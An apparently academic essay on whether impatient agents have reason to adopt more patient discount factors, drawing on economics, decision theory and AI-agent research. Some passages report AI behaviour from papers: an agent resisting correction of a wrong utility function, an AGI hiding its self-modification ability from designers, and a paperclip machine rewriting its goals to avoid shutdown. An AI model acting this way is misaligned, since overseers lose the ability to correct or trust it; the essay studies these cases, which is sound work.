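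Everitt and colleagues keep the discount factor fixed. If Ida could change hers and judged each possible δ by the score she would have after adopting it, her choice would depend on the unit of money. In millions of dollars, her plan scores −28.1 with her weights and Peter's plan scores −97.1 with his, so she would stay as she is. In single dollars, the plans score about 110 and 363, so she would become patient. Switching to single dollars adds the same amount to the utility of every year, and Peter's weights add up to more than hers, so the change raises his score more. The choice of unit makes no difference to Ida's life, so this method can't give her a reason to change.

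The ignorant agent judges the future by its present utility function, but it predicts that it will keep acting as it does now however it modifies itself, so it thinks modifications make no difference. If someone offered an ignorant Ida a dollar to take a pill that would make her as patient as Peter, she would take the dollar, because she would expect to spend 10 per cent of her wealth a year with or without the pill. She would then spend 3 per cent a year and be far worse off by the objective she had when she agreed.

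The realistic agent avoids this mistake because it correctly predicts how it would act after a modification but judges the results by its present utility function. If the chess program were built this way, it would leave its utility function alone, because a successor satisfied with any move would win fewer games. Everitt and colleagues proved that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later switches to also acts optimally by the original utility function. This result covers only situations the agent actually gets into, so a later policy could include bad instructions for situations that never arise.

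Everitt and colleagues also dropped Hibbard's assumption that the agent changes only for a strict gain. Hibbard had shown that one of the best policies leaves the agent's goals alone, and they showed that all the best policies do, apart from allowing modifications that are harmless by the original utility function. A realistic agent might, for instance, make its own code run faster. By the same reasoning, Ida could take the pill without loss if her money were locked in an annuity she could neither save from nor borrow against, since her discount factor would then have no effect on her spending.

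Everitt and colleagues describe the good performance of realistic agents as nearly tautological, and that seems right. Someone who values the future by her present aims, and who can foresee what she would do with other aims, will find that no other aims would serve her present ones better. The result is useful because it identifies these two conditions and shows what goes wrong when either is missing. The theorem assumes that the utility of each step lies between 0 and 1, which isn't true of Ida's logarithmic utility, but the comparison of V(a′) with V(a*) doesn't need that assumption.

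Being realistic in this sense isn't always desirable. Everitt and colleagues point out that if designers give a realistic AI agent the wrong utility function, it will resist their attempts to correct it.

### The timing objection

Some philosophers deny that rationality requires an agent to keep its goals. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, distinguish means-rationality, which is taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. The argument for goal preservation appeals only to means-rationality. They argue that an agent does not, by abandoning a goal, fail to take a required means to any goal it has.

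Southan answered readers' objections in a LessWrong discussion of the timing paper. One example from that discussion is Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose this goal overnight. She spends the whole first day painting and doesn't press the button, so on the second day she no longer cares about the wall and does nothing about it. She works towards her goal for as long as she has it, so according to Southan and his co-authors, there is no time at which she is irrational.

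The same reasoning would apply to Ida. Suppose she takes the patience pill on New Year's Eve. Until that night she has spent exactly what is optimal for a δ of 0.90, and from the next morning she spends what is optimal for a δ of 0.97. Her spending in every year suits the discount factor she has that year.

One critic in the LessWrong discussion made the obvious reply that Marian goes wrong when she decides not to press the button. She still wants the wall to be blue, and she knows that it won't be unless she goes on wanting it. Keeping the goal is therefore a necessary means to achieving it, and she fails to take that means while she still has the goal. The paper anticipates this reply. It accepts that an agent would normally be irrational to make sure that it will later lack the means it needs, but it makes an exception when the missing means is the goal itself, because the agent then fails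 only after it has stopped having the goal.

It is hard to see why that exception should hold for Marian. Suppose that on the first evening, while she still wants a blue wall, she throws away her only brush and has no way of getting another. This would be irrational by anyone's standards. Letting the goal lapse also ensures that the wall stays unpainted, and she makes that decision too while she wants it painted. The critic argues that means-rationality concerns whether an agent takes the necessary means, and an agent can fail to do that long before the goal goes unachieved.

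The exception is more plausible for aims that depend on the agent still having the desire. Someone who wants cake tomorrow may want to have it only if she still feels like it then. She has no reason to protect her appetite overnight, and nothing has gone wrong if it disappears. Southan, Ward and Semler may be right about agents whose goals are all conditional in this way.

Other readers tried to state the difference formally. One compared an agent that maximizes the sum of future values as judged by its present goal with an agent that judges each future value by the goal it has at that time. The first would try to keep its goal. The second, in this reader's view, would want to switch at once to goals that were very easy to achieve, as the hedonistic agent does. Southan replied that AI systems might well be of the first kind, but that this would be because of how people had built them. The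 paper disputes only the narrower claim that instrumental rationality alone would lead any superintelligent agent to preserve its goals.

Another reader objected that the argument works only for myopic agents, which consider nothing beyond their next step. Southan denied this and said the real disagreement was about what it means to have a goal. He also said he wasn't predicting that AI systems would abandon their goals, and he agreed that keeping a goal is usually a good way to achieve it.

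An agent can have a reason to do something without being irrational if it doesn't do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* separates reasons from rationality with the example of a madman who intends to start a nuclear war and knows he can do it only by pressing a certain button. Intending to press the button would make his intentions coherent, but on many views he has no good reason to press it. Southan and his co-authors are writing about what rationality requires. Even if it doesn't require Ida to keep her discount factor, her own aims give her a reason to keep it, because keeping it serves the sum she is trying to maximize.

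This reason depends on Ida's objective, which gives weight to her consumption in year ten whether or not she still discounts at the same rate by then. If she instead cared about year ten only to the extent that she would care about it when it came, she would be more like the person who wants cake, and the timing objection would be stronger.

### What follows if the objection succeeds

Suppose Southan, Ward and Semler are right, and Ida has no reason to keep a discount factor of 0.90. She could then take the patience pill without being irrational, but it doesn't follow that she has any reason to take it.

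*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), a paper on designing AI systems, looks for goals that give an agent no incentive to resist an update to its goals. It separately tests whether a goal gives the agent an incentive to change itself, which the paper calls goal tampering. The test caps the value of every future in which the agent's goal has changed. Measured by the original goal, such a future can count for no more than it would have if the goal had stayed the same. If the cap changes which actions are best, the original goal encouraged tampering.

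Ida's objective passes this test. By her present objective, the future in which she becomes like Peter is worth −33.4, and the one in which she stays the same is worth −28.1. Capping the first figure at the second changes nothing, because the first is already lower. So her objective gives her no incentive to become patient, whether or not it gives her an incentive to stay impatient.

If the timing objection excuses Ida for moving from 0.90 to 0.97, it equally excuses her for moving to 0.50, or for losing interest in consumption and devoting her fortune to painting walls. It would also excuse Peter for becoming as impatient as Ida. The objection doesn't depend on which of them is going to be rich, so it can't make Peter's wealth a reason for Ida to lower her discount rate.

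## From "patient agents win" to "be patient"

By Ida's own objective, no plan beats the one she already has, and Peter's fortune plays no part in the calculation that shows this. Someone impressed by the fortune may still feel that it ought to count for something. Set out in steps, the thought is:

1. Patient agents end up with nearly all the wealth.
2. Ending up with more wealth is doing better.
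3. An agent has a reason to acquire the traits of those who do better.
4. So an impatient agent has a reason to become patient.

The first premise is a selection claim about which types of agent come to hold most of the wealth. It has exceptions, but it is true of Ida and Peter, so we can grant it. The conclusion follows only if "better" means the same thing in the second and third premises.

The third premise sounds plausible because copying successful people is often sensible. If Peter had Ida's discount factor and earned 7 per cent on his money while she earned 5, his larger fortune after a few years would be good evidence that he knew something useful to her. *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* has a stranger example, in which a demon scans people's brains and tortures anyone who is too rational, so it would be in your interests to become less rational. In both cases the trait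 brings the agent something it already wants, either a higher return or freedom from torture. The premise is much less plausible when people have succeeded at something the agent doesn't care about. So, for each meaning of "better", we need to ask whether Ida wants to do better in that sense.

### Having more wealth in the end

If doing better just means ending up richer, the second premise is true by definition. The third then gives Ida a reason to acquire whatever trait leads to the largest fortune. Peter has $2.5 million after fifty years, but he would have $6.9 million with a δ of 0.99 and $11.5 million if he never spent anything. So if the third premise gives Ida a reason to become like Peter, it also gives Peter a reason to spend nothing. That is the worst possible choice by his own objective, since the logarithm of zero consumption is minus infinity.

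A ranking by wealth on a given date also leaves out what people spent before then. In year fifty, Ida's fortune is worth about $5,000 and Peter's about $218,000, discounted to the first day at the 5 per cent that the account pays. Peter has more left because he has consumed about $782,000 of his original $1 million, discounted the same way, while Ida has consumed about $995,000 of hers.

### Surviving

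Survival sounds more like something that everyone wants. But an agent can vanish, as the models of long-run wealth use the word, without dying.

Suppose Ida needs $20,000 a year to live and gets utility only from what she spends above that, again on a logarithmic scale. An income of $20,000 a year for ever costs $420,000 at 5 per cent. Her best plan is to set that sum aside and spend a tenth of the balance of her other $580,000 each year, so she spends $78,000 in the first year, including the $20,000 she needs to live. Her yearly spending then falls towards $20,000 but never below it. With a δ of 0.90 she stays alive for ever, but her share of wealth still tends to zero because Peter's fortune keeps growing.

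Survival in the technical sense also depends on who else is in the market. Suppose a third investor, Nora, opens an account at the same bank with a δ of 0.98. Peter now fails to survive too. If he and Nora start with equal fortunes, his share of their joint wealth falls to 1 per cent after about 450 years. Yet he has the same money and the same return as before, and he may never hear of Nora. If agents' reasons came from survival, her arrival would give him a reason to change his character.

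Ida would have to raise her discount factor to 0.97 to survive alongside Peter. At 0.969 she would vanish, just as she would at 0.50, even though her life at 0.969 would be almost the same as her life at 0.97. It is hard to think of an ordinary aim for which that difference of 0.001 would be decisive.

### Pleasing one's later self

Ida may care more about what she will think in year fifty, when she has only $59,000 left. If her later self attaches no value to past consumption, she will wish she had spent less, but so would the later self of anyone who had spent anything. She could avoid this regret only by never spending, and then she would never have anything to enjoy.

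If her later self does value the past, her verdict depends on the weights she uses. If she extends her discounting backwards, so that each year counts for 1/0.90 times as much as the one after it, she will rank whole lives exactly as she did on the first day and approve of the one she chose. If she weighs all years equally, she will wish that she had saved more. Sidgwick objects to impatience itself on this ground, and his objection doesn't depend on Peter's wealth.

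If Ida took a pill that raised her δ to 0.97, she would later be glad of it, because Peter's plan is the best one by her new weights. But she would also be glad afterwards if she took a pill that lowered her δ to 0.80. With logarithmic utility and a fixed return, each discount factor has its own optimal saving rate. She would therefore approve of any change in her δ after making it, so that approval doesn't favour patience.

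### Better options and richer agents

Part of the inference's appeal may come from the word "dominate", which has two uses. In decision theory, one option dominates another if, by the chooser's own utility, it is at least as good in every state and better in some. Suppose a second bank offers Ida the same 5 per cent plus $100 if a coin lands heads. Moving her money there dominates leaving it where it is, so she has a reason to move whatever her discount factor and the odds on the coin.

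When economists say that patient investors come to dominate a market, they are comparing people. Peter dominates Ida in this sense because he ends up with more wealth than she does. But neither of them is trying to maximize eventual wealth, and the comparison doesn't identify any option that Ida would prefer to the one she chose.

Peter's plan would give Ida less to spend than her own in each of the first seventeen years, so it does not dominate hers as an option. A dominating plan would give her at least as much in every year and more in some, and she would have a reason to adopt it however impatient she was. No such plan exists, because hers already uses up the whole fortune, and any plan that gives her more in one year must give her less in another.

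An agent can even come out ahead of its rivals by choosing an option that is worse by its own standard. Schaffer, in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, describes "spiteful" behaviour available to firms with market power. Suppose two firms each earn $10 million a year, and one of them floods the market, which cuts its own profit to $8 million and its rival's to $5 million. It now earns more than its rival, but $2 million less than before. Schaffer uses such cases to show that profit-maximizing firms are not always the best survivors.

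### "Why ain'cha rich?"

Newcomb's problem, a standard puzzle in decision theory, separates the two kinds of dominance in a different way. A very reliable predictor has put $1,000 in a clear box. He has also put $1 million in a closed box if he predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing in it otherwise. You may take the closed box or both. Taking both dominates as an option, because it gets you $1,000 more whatever the closed box contains. But people who take only the closed box nearly always leave with $1 million, while people who take both nearly always leave with $1,000.

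Lewis, a two-boxer, took the title of *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981) from the one-boxers' taunt. He answered that he never had a choice about the million, because it was either there or not there before he chose. He quoted the moral Allan Gibbard and William Harper had drawn, that if someone predicts behaviour very well and pays for predicted irrationality, "irrationality will be richly rewarded".

One-boxers can reject that moral. They value an option by the money they expect, conditional on choosing it. With a predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time, this is $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for two. By this standard, one-boxing is better if the predictor is right more than 50.05 per cent of the time.

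Lewis tried to imagine a predictor who rewards choices that are irrational by the one-boxers' standard, and found that there couldn't be one. If the predictor credibly promises a million for a choice, people who make it can expect to be rich, which makes the choice rational by that standard. So one-boxers can consistently regard their winnings as evidence that they are right, and two-boxers can consistently regard them as a prize for irrationality. Lewis called this a standoff, and *Richness and rationality* (2018) also concludes that the argument from riches doesn't settle whether the two-boxers' theory, causal decision theory, is correct.

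The taunt has some force in Newcomb's problem because both sides want money. In *Riches and Rationality*, a two-boxer named Chloe tells a one-boxer named Erica that comparing their winnings isn't fair, because Erica had more money in front of her. Ida can't say that to Peter, because they had the same fortune and the same account, so every plan open to him was open to her. She can say instead that she wanted something different and got it.

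The one-boxers' way of valuing options doesn't help Peter's case either. If Ida saves like Peter, she can expect to end up as rich as he does, but by her objective that life scores −33.4, lower than the −28.1 for her own. Her problem has no predictor and no box filled before she chose, so one-boxers and two-boxers should give her the same advice.

### A more patient average without more patient people

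As Peter gets richer, patience spreads in the sense that a patient person owns more of the money. The two investors' wealth-weighted average discount factor starts at 0.935. After fifty years, Peter owns 97.7 per cent of their wealth and the average is about 0.968, but their individual discount factors are still 0.90 for Ida and 0.97 for Peter.

The biologist George Price developed a general way to describe such changes. *The Nature of Selection* (Price 1995), written around 1971 and published after his death, gives the example of a row of flasks holding solutions of different strengths. Someone pours a lot from the strong flasks and a little from the weak ones, each into its own beaker. The average strength goes up, although the solution in each beaker is exactly as strong as in the flask it came from. Price wanted a definition of selection that left out preferences and decisions, so that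 it would cover crystals and companies as well as animals.

The equation named after him divides any change in an average into two parts. In the form that Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, uses, applied to discount factors, it is

change in average δ = Cov(w_i, δ_i) + E(w_i · Δδ_i)

Here w_i is investor i's final share of wealth divided by their initial share, and Δδ_i is the change in that investor's own discount factor. The covariance and the average E both weight investors by their initial shares. The first term measures selection, the change from some investors gaining share at the expense of others. The second, which Gardner calls transmission, measures the change from individual investors becoming more or less patient.

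Ida's share falls from 50 to 2.3 per cent, so her w is 0.046, and Peter's is 1.954. The selection term is

½(0.046)(0.90) + ½(1.954)(0.97) − 0.935 ≈ 0.033

The transmission term is zero because neither δ moves. Selection therefore accounts for the whole rise from 0.935 to 0.968.

The same rise could have happened without selection. Suppose the two investors had put their money into identical annuities that they could neither save from nor borrow against. Their shares would have stayed equal, so the average would have reached 0.968 only if at least one investor's δ had changed. For example, Ida's could have risen from 0.90 to about 0.967. Anyone who saw only the average could not tell this history from the real one.

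In the first year, the two investors together spend 6.5 per cent of their wealth, and in year fifty they spend about 3.2 per cent. An economist who modelled them as a single household would find that the household had learned to save. The economist could easily mistake this change in the average for a change in a person, and conclude that each investor had a reason to save more.

Selection also slows as patient investors gain a larger share of wealth. Each investor's wealth grows by a factor of 1.05δ a year, so over one year w_i is δ_i divided by the average δ, and the selection term equals the variance of δ divided by its average. This term is about 0.0013 in the first year and 0.0001 by year fifty, when impatient investors hold little of the wealth. Ida still loses 5.5 per cent of her wealth every year.

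Okasha and Otsuka stress in *The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change* that the equation is only an identity. A covariance between patience and growth doesn't show that patience causes growth. Patient people might happen to bank where interest is higher. Okasha and Otsuka also point out that w appears in both terms, so the equation doesn't always separate the effect of selection from that of individual change. Neither problem arises for Ida and Peter, because we know that their discount factors determine how fast their fortunes grow and that these factors don't change.

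Biological selection depends on parents passing their traits to offspring. Blume and Easley say the comparison with biology becomes "simply opaque" when one looks for an equivalent of this inheritance in a market. Money moves from one trader to another, but a trader who loses wealth to Peter does not acquire his patience.

### Selection as a defence of maximizing

Economists used selection to defend their prediction that firms behave as if they maximize profit. In the middle of the twentieth century, critics complained that real managers had neither the information nor the tools to make the necessary calculations. Armen Alchian answered in 1950 that firms making profits survive and firms making losses disappear, whatever their managers were thinking. In 1953, Milton Friedman argued that a business whose behaviour happens to fit rational maximization will prosper and expand, while others will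 shrink unless they get outside support.

Alchian was the more cautious of the two. *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis* (Dutta and Radner, 1999) notes that he thought a firm needed only to do better than its rivals to survive, which it can do while falling far short of the best possible.

Neither argument requires a manager to have any reason to maximize. Friedman's would work even if managers chose their policies by coin toss, as long as the market then sorted the results. Applied to Ida and Peter, it would support a forecast that wealth in their market will eventually behave as if its owner had a δ close to 0.97. That forecast is correct, but an argument of this kind can't support any further conclusion.

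Tjalling Koopmans objected in 1957 that if selection is the reason to believe that firms maximize profit, then "we should postulate that basis itself", because selection leads to maximization only in certain circumstances. A 2002 model by Blume and Easley shows why the difference matters. Firms in the model grow by reinvesting their earnings, and only those that maximize profit survive, but the long-run outcome is still inefficient. An economist who assumed that every firm maximizes profit would reach the wrong conclusion about welfare, even though the assumption is true of every surviving firm.

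### Firms that maximize profits and fail

Dutta and Radner asked whether the maximizers survive at all. In their model, a firm has a stock of capital that rises and falls with random earnings. The owner can pay some of it out at any time, and the firm fails if its capital reaches zero. Profit is the expected sum of all payouts, discounted at the market rate of interest.

Dutta and Radner first considered measuring profit by earnings, whether or not the firm paid them out. Payouts only bring failure closer, so the best policy under that definition would be to pay out nothing, and investors would never receive a return. They rejected the definition for this reason.

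When profit means payouts, the owner's best policy is to pay out all capital above a threshold and nothing below it. A dollar kept in the firm protects it against a run of losses, and this protection is worth most when capital is low. As capital grows, each further dollar adds less protection, until at the threshold it is worth no more in the firm than paid out. If the owner can also choose how much risk to take, she acts as though only survival mattered when capital is near zero, and maximizes average earnings when it reaches the threshold.

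A firm run this way never has more capital than the threshold to protect it. Each time its capital is at the threshold, there is some chance that the firm will lose all of it before returning to the threshold. If that chance were 1 per cent, the firm would have a 37 per cent chance of surviving a hundred such cycles and almost no chance of surviving a thousand. The firm is certain to fail eventually, and the expected time until it does is finite.

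If a firm earns $100,000 a year on average, with a standard deviation of $200,000, and the interest rate is 5 per cent, the threshold is about $838,000. The table compares four policies for a firm that starts with that much capital.

| Policy | Chance of lasting for ever | Value of payouts to investors |
|---|---|---|
| Pay out everything above $838,000 (maximum profit) | 0 | $2.0 million |
| Pay out $90,000 a year | 34% | $1.4 million |
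| Pay out $50,000 a year | 88% | $0.9 million |
| Pay out nothing | 98% | 0 |

Of the four policies, only the one that is best for investors is sure to fail. The policy with the best chance of lasting is worthless to them. The profit-maximizing firm lasts about 120 years on average. If it were more patient, with an interest rate of 1 per cent, the threshold would rise to about $1.5 million and its average life to about 4,000 years, but it would still be certain to fail.

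Dutta and Radner found that competition for capital forces only the least productive of the funded firms to maximize profit. A more productive firm can pay investors the market return and still have earnings left over, which its owner can use to build a bigger reserve. If new firms of both kinds keep arriving, the number of maximizers levels off while the firms that never fail accumulate. For example, if one profit-maximizing firm and one that pays out $50,000 start up every year, there will eventually be about 120 of the first kind at any time, and after a thousand years there will be around 880 of the second.

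The selection argument holds in this model if anyone can copy the most productive type of firm instantly and without limit, because then no investor would settle for less than the maximum return. Any delay in copying makes the argument fail. Dutta and Radner's result also depends on firms being unable to raise new money cheaply when they run out, and their model leaves out takeovers, which might punish owners who hoard capital.

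An investor with shares in many profit-maximizing firms would have little to regret when one of them closed. She would have received payouts worth more than any other policy could have given her, and she could invest them in new firms. Telling her firms to adopt the traits of the longest-lasting firms would be bad advice, even though nearly all the firms around her would have those traits.

### Aims that use up their means

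A defender of the inference can leave Peter out and argue from Ida's case alone. Ida wants to consume, which takes money, but pursuing that aim gradually uses up her money, until in year fifty she can spend only $5,900. On this view, an aim is defective if pursuing it destroys the means to pursue it, and Peter's millions merely show what Ida would have kept with a sound aim.

But people often achieve an aim by using up their resources. A foundation set up to wipe out a disease might spend its whole endowment in ten years and close when the last case is cured, having done what its founders wanted. An aim is self-defeating if pursuing it achieves it less well than pursuing something else would. Ida's aim isn't self-defeating, because by her own objective every other discount factor she could adopt leads to a life that is no better and usually worse.

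The defender could answer that the foundation had finished its work, while Ida still wants things. In year fifty she is as keen to consume as ever, but she has only 6 per cent of the money. This is a better objection, because the later Ida loses out. But whether her loss makes the original plan a mistake depends on how much weight the later years should have had. If they deserve equal weight, then Ida went wrong on the first day, and so did Peter, to a lesser degree, because he gives year fifty only 22 per cent of the weight he gives the present. That argument has to be about how much different times matter, not how much money anyone ends up with.

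Losing influence matters to an agent who wants influence, but Ida, as described, doesn't. Calling her aim defective because agents who hold it lose their influence therefore just restates the first premise. The argument still needs the same missing step from what lasts to what she has reason to want.

The objection is most tempting in extreme cases. With a δ of 0.10, Ida would spend $900,000 of her million in the first year and have about $13 left after five. Most people would feel that something had gone badly wrong. To test whether this feeling has anything to do with winning, suppose everyone else with an account at the bank discounts just as steeply. Now nobody gets ahead of Ida and her share of the wealth never falls, but she still ends up with about $13. This suggests that the feeling comes from how little she has left.

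## When an impatient agent does have a reason to become patient

The argument that no new discount factor could serve Ida better assumed that she would carry out her own plan, that her discount factor didn't affect what other people offered her, and that she cared only about her own consumption. Many agents don't meet all of these assumptions. Some of them have a reason to become more patient, but others have a reason only to look patient or to save more.

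### Later selves who won't follow the plan

Tom could do a chore tomorrow that would lower his utility by 6 units that day and raise it by 8 the day after. He gives today full weight and every later day the same weight of 0.6, a pattern economists call present bias. Today he values the chore at 0.6 × (8 − 6) = 1.2, so he wants to do it. Tomorrow the loss will be immediate, and he will value the chore at 0.6 × 8 − 6 = −1.2, so he won't do it.

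If Tom could make tomorrow's self more patient, he would gain 1.2 units by the objective he has today. Tomorrow's self will do the chore if he gives the following day a weight of more than 0.75 (6/8), and a pill that removed his present bias overnight would achieve that. Because Tom can't count on carrying out his best plan, he has a reason, by his own aims, to lower the discount rate of his later selves.

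Someone who discounts exponentially with a δ of 0.6 has no such reason. She values the chore at 0.36 × 8 − 0.6 × 6 = −0.72 today and at −1.2 tomorrow. She rejects it on both days, so a pill that made her do it would leave her worse off by both today's and tomorrow's objectives.

Even Tom has no reason to become patient today. If the chore meant a loss of 6 today and a gain of 8 tomorrow, he would value it at −1.2 now and refuse it. He wants his patience to begin tomorrow. Strotz noticed that this is common. The US Army, for example, offered volunteers a furlough that began on the day they enlisted, which appealed to men who wanted the security of the army but not right away.

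Disagreement between selves can also give an agent a reason to make her later selves less patient. Suppose a wine collector gives the present day a weight of 1 and every later day a weight of 1.5. Drinking her best bottle tomorrow would give her 10 units of pleasure, and each further day of waiting reduces that by a fifth. Today she plans to drink it tomorrow, because she values that at 15 and drinking it the day after at 12. Tomorrow she will compare 10 with 12 and decide to wait, and she will go on waiting until the wine is undrinkable. Strotz mentions this pattern as a kind of miserliness.

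### Binding a later self or changing it

Tom doesn't have to change his preferences to get the chore done. Strotz described two other strategies for people who foresee that they will abandon their plans. One is precommitment, which means removing later options or setting up a penalty for using them. His examples include Christmas savings clubs that pay little interest, and his own choice to receive his salary over twelve months instead of nine. Laibson (1997) credits Strotz with showing that people who don't discount exponentially will want to constrain their future choices.

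The other strategy, which Strotz called consistent planning, is to choose the best plan among those that one's later selves will follow. If Tom can't bind himself, he should admit that he won't do the chore and avoid buying the materials for it.

Changing his preferences can be better for Tom than making a binding promise if he might learn something before he acts. Suppose the chore has a one-in-four chance of costing 20 instead of 6, and he will find out which in the morning. A promise to do it whatever happens is worth 0.6 × (8 − 9.5) = −0.9 to him today, because the average cost is 9.5. A patient later self would do the chore only if it cost 6, which is worth 0.6 × ¾ × (8 − 6) = 0.9 to him today. Strotz thought uncertainty was the reason people don't precommit more often.

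Not everyone who favours the present is in Tom's position. Ericson and Laibson point out that people can prioritise present enjoyment without wanting commitment or having inconsistent preferences. For instance, someone who keeps changing his mind because he forecasts distant rewards badly needs better forecasts, and committing to a plan in advance might only make him stick to a mistake.

The sums at stake can be large. Suppose Tom has $1 million in the same kind of account as Ida and Peter, with logarithmic utility. He agrees with Peter about any two later years (δ of 0.97 between them), but he gives every later year 0.6 times the weight Peter does. This year has a weight of 1 and all the later years together have a weight of 19.4, so he spends 1/20.4 of his wealth, or 4.9 per cent. He wants to spend 3 per cent a year from next year on, but when next year comes, he will spend 4.9 per cent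 again. By his present objective, this overspending is as bad as losing 14 per cent of the money he sets aside this year, so he would pay up to that much to make his later selves as patient as Peter.

An exponential discounter with a δ of 0.951 would also spend 4.9 per cent every year, but she would pay nothing to change her later selves. Their bank statements alone wouldn't show which of the two had a reason to become more patient. *Myopia and Inconsistency in the Neoclassical Growth Model* reaches a similar result for a whole economy. If households with logarithmic utility can't commit themselves, the economy in some respects resembles one with exponential discounters, but its households would benefit from being able to commit.

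### Artificial agents that disagree with their later selves

*An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* considers an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI system with broad human-level abilities or better, that gives a reward t days away a weight of 1/(1+t). Most ways of discounting the future are inconsistent over time, so an AGI might well have one of them if its goals emerged unpredictably from its code or imitated human preferences. On Monday, this agent learns that on Tuesday it will have to choose between 16 units of reward that day and 30 on Wednesday. It values the first option at 16/2 = 8 and the second at 30/3 = 10, so it wants to wait. On Tuesday the values will be 16 and 30/2 = 15, so it will take the 16.

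If the agent can rewrite its utility function, it can prevent this by switching on Monday to weights of 1/(1+t+m), where m is the number of days since the switch. On Tuesday m is 1, so the options are again worth 8 and 10, and the agent waits. Adding m makes each later self use the weights that Monday's self would have wanted.

This change makes the agent steadily more patient. The agent would otherwise always give the next day half the weight of the current one, but now the ratio is two-thirds on Tuesday, three-quarters on Wednesday and about 0.997 after a year. So this artificial agent has a reason to lower its own discount rate, although it would have the same reason if there were no other agents. The timing also matters, because if the agent waits until Tuesday to rewrite itself, it will lock in Tuesday's weights and take the 16.

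The paper gives several reasons why an AGI might not make the change. Its designers might have blocked it from doing so, or the agent might delay to hide the ability from them. It might also control its later self by other means, such as reducing that self's intelligence or information so that it defers to the earlier plan. Relativity adds another difficulty, because m depends on a clock. If the agent sent a copy on a year-long trip so fast that only a day passed on board, the returning copy would give the next day two-thirds of the current day's weight, while the original would give it 0.997 of that weight.

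### Bargaining with a patient opponent

An agent that never disagrees with its later selves may still get better terms from other people if they think it is patient. Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, studied two players who take turns proposing how to divide a sum of money. If one rejects an offer, both must wait a round before the next proposal.

Suppose Sam makes the first proposal to Olga, and let their discount factors per round be δ₁ and δ₂. Let x be the share Sam keeps when he proposes, and y the share Olga keeps when she does. Olga will accept any offer at least as good as waiting a round for y, so Sam has to offer her δ₂y. By the same reasoning, Olga has to offer Sam δ₁x when it is her turn. Therefore

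x = 1 − δ₂y and y = 1 − δ₁x

and solving for x gives

x = (1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂)

Rubinstein proved that this is the only division the players can reach if neither of them relies on threats that they wouldn't carry out.

With δ₁ = 0.5 and δ₂ = 0.9, Sam gets 18 per cent, so if the sum is $100,000, he gets about $18,000 and Olga about $82,000. If Sam instead sends a delegate who has a discount factor of 0.9, earns a small commission on Sam's share and has full authority to settle, Sam's share rises to 0.1/0.19, or 53 per cent. Economists call this strategic delegation.

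Sam's impatience doesn't reduce the value of the gain, because he gets the money at once. Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (2011) note in *One-Sided Uncertainty and Delay in Reputational Bargaining* that the players in Rubinstein's equilibrium agree immediately. Even someone who cared only about today would want a patient delegate, since his share would rise from 10 to 53 per cent.

The assumption that an agent's discount factor has no effect on its options fails here. Olga accepts a proposal that gives Sam 53 per cent only because he is willing to wait.

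An agent can lose little by waiting for reasons other than patience. Rubinstein also considered players who lose a fixed sum each round instead of discounting. The first proposer then gets everything if his cost is lower than his opponent's. If his cost is higher, he gets only an amount equal to his opponent's cost. Paying less for a hotel room during the talks could therefore decide the outcome.

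Access to money may also make patience unnecessary. If Ida and Peter bargained over a small sum, with a year between rounds, both would value next year's dollar at 1/1.05, because both could draw on accounts that pay 5 per cent. Whoever went first would get 51 per cent. Sam does badly with a discount factor of 0.5 because he has no savings or credit to live on while he waits, and a loan would help him as much as becoming more patient would.

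*An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model* gives some reason to doubt the exact figures. The players had unequal discount factors, and learning and fairness affected the outcomes. The data fitted well with a model in which people adjust from one negotiation to the next and tend to refuse unequal offers. A real Sam might therefore turn down a very low offer and get more than 18 per cent without hiring anyone.

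### Why the patience must be visible, and for how long

Sam gains nothing immediately from a secret change. If Olga still thinks that his discount factor is 0.5, she expects to keep 91 per cent when her turn comes, so she will reject any proposal that gives her less than 82 per cent now. He could hold out until she realized her mistake, but if that took two rounds, the 53 per cent he would then get would be worth only 13 per cent by his original objective, less than the 18 per cent he could have had at the start.

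Olga also has to believe that Sam will stay patient if she refuses. If the pill wore off at midnight, it would be useless to him because she could wait until morning. Ideally it would last only until they signed, since after that he would have no use for patience and would rather spend the money as he always meant to.

If Ida permanently became as patient as Peter, she would later spend her money in a way that, by her present objective, is as bad as losing 41 per cent of it. Better terms would have to raise her total wealth by 70 per cent to make up for that. If she instead used a delegate, or became patient only until the deal was done, any gain larger than the fee would be enough.

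Olga can hire a delegate as well. The table shows Sam's share when either side can send someone with a discount factor of 0.99.

| | Olga bargains for herself (0.9) | Olga sends a delegate (0.99) |
|---|---|---|
| Sam bargains for himself (0.5) | 18% | 2% |
| Sam sends a delegate (0.99) | 92% | 50% |

Sam and Olga each do better with a delegate, whatever the other does. If both send one, they end up with roughly equal shares, so Sam is better off and Olga worse off than if delegates didn't exist. The total is still $100,000, and they have to pay two delegates out of it.

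### The robber and the drug

In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit used a case from the economist Thomas Schelling in which someone benefits from a change unrelated to patience. A robber threatens to shoot a man's children unless the man opens the safe where he keeps his gold. The man expects the robber to kill the whole family after taking the gold, and the police are several minutes away. So he takes a drug that makes him briefly irrational, and the robber can see that threats no longer affect him.

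The man is rational to take the drug and make himself irrational for a quarter of an hour, but what he does under its influence is still irrational. His reason for taking it doesn't show that irrational people are right about anything. In the same way, Sam's reason to be patient during a negotiation doesn't show that he was wrong to discount heavily.

Against some threats, visible impatience would be more useful than patience. Suppose a blackmailer can cause 100 units of harm in twenty years. Peter would give up as much as 54 units today to prevent it (100 × 0.97^20), but Ida would give up only 12. If blackmailers choose their victims by how much they can extract, Peter has a reason to become more like Ida, at least until the blackmailers lose interest.

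Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, extend this idea to AI systems. They argue that an AGI will usually want to change its utility function only if it cares how other agents treat it, those agents can at least partly observe the function, and it expects the change to be an improvement by its present standards. In one of their examples, a machine cares only about making paperclips, and its programmers are thinking of switching it off. It rewrites its goals to include their welfare because it will make more paperclips that way than if they shut it down.

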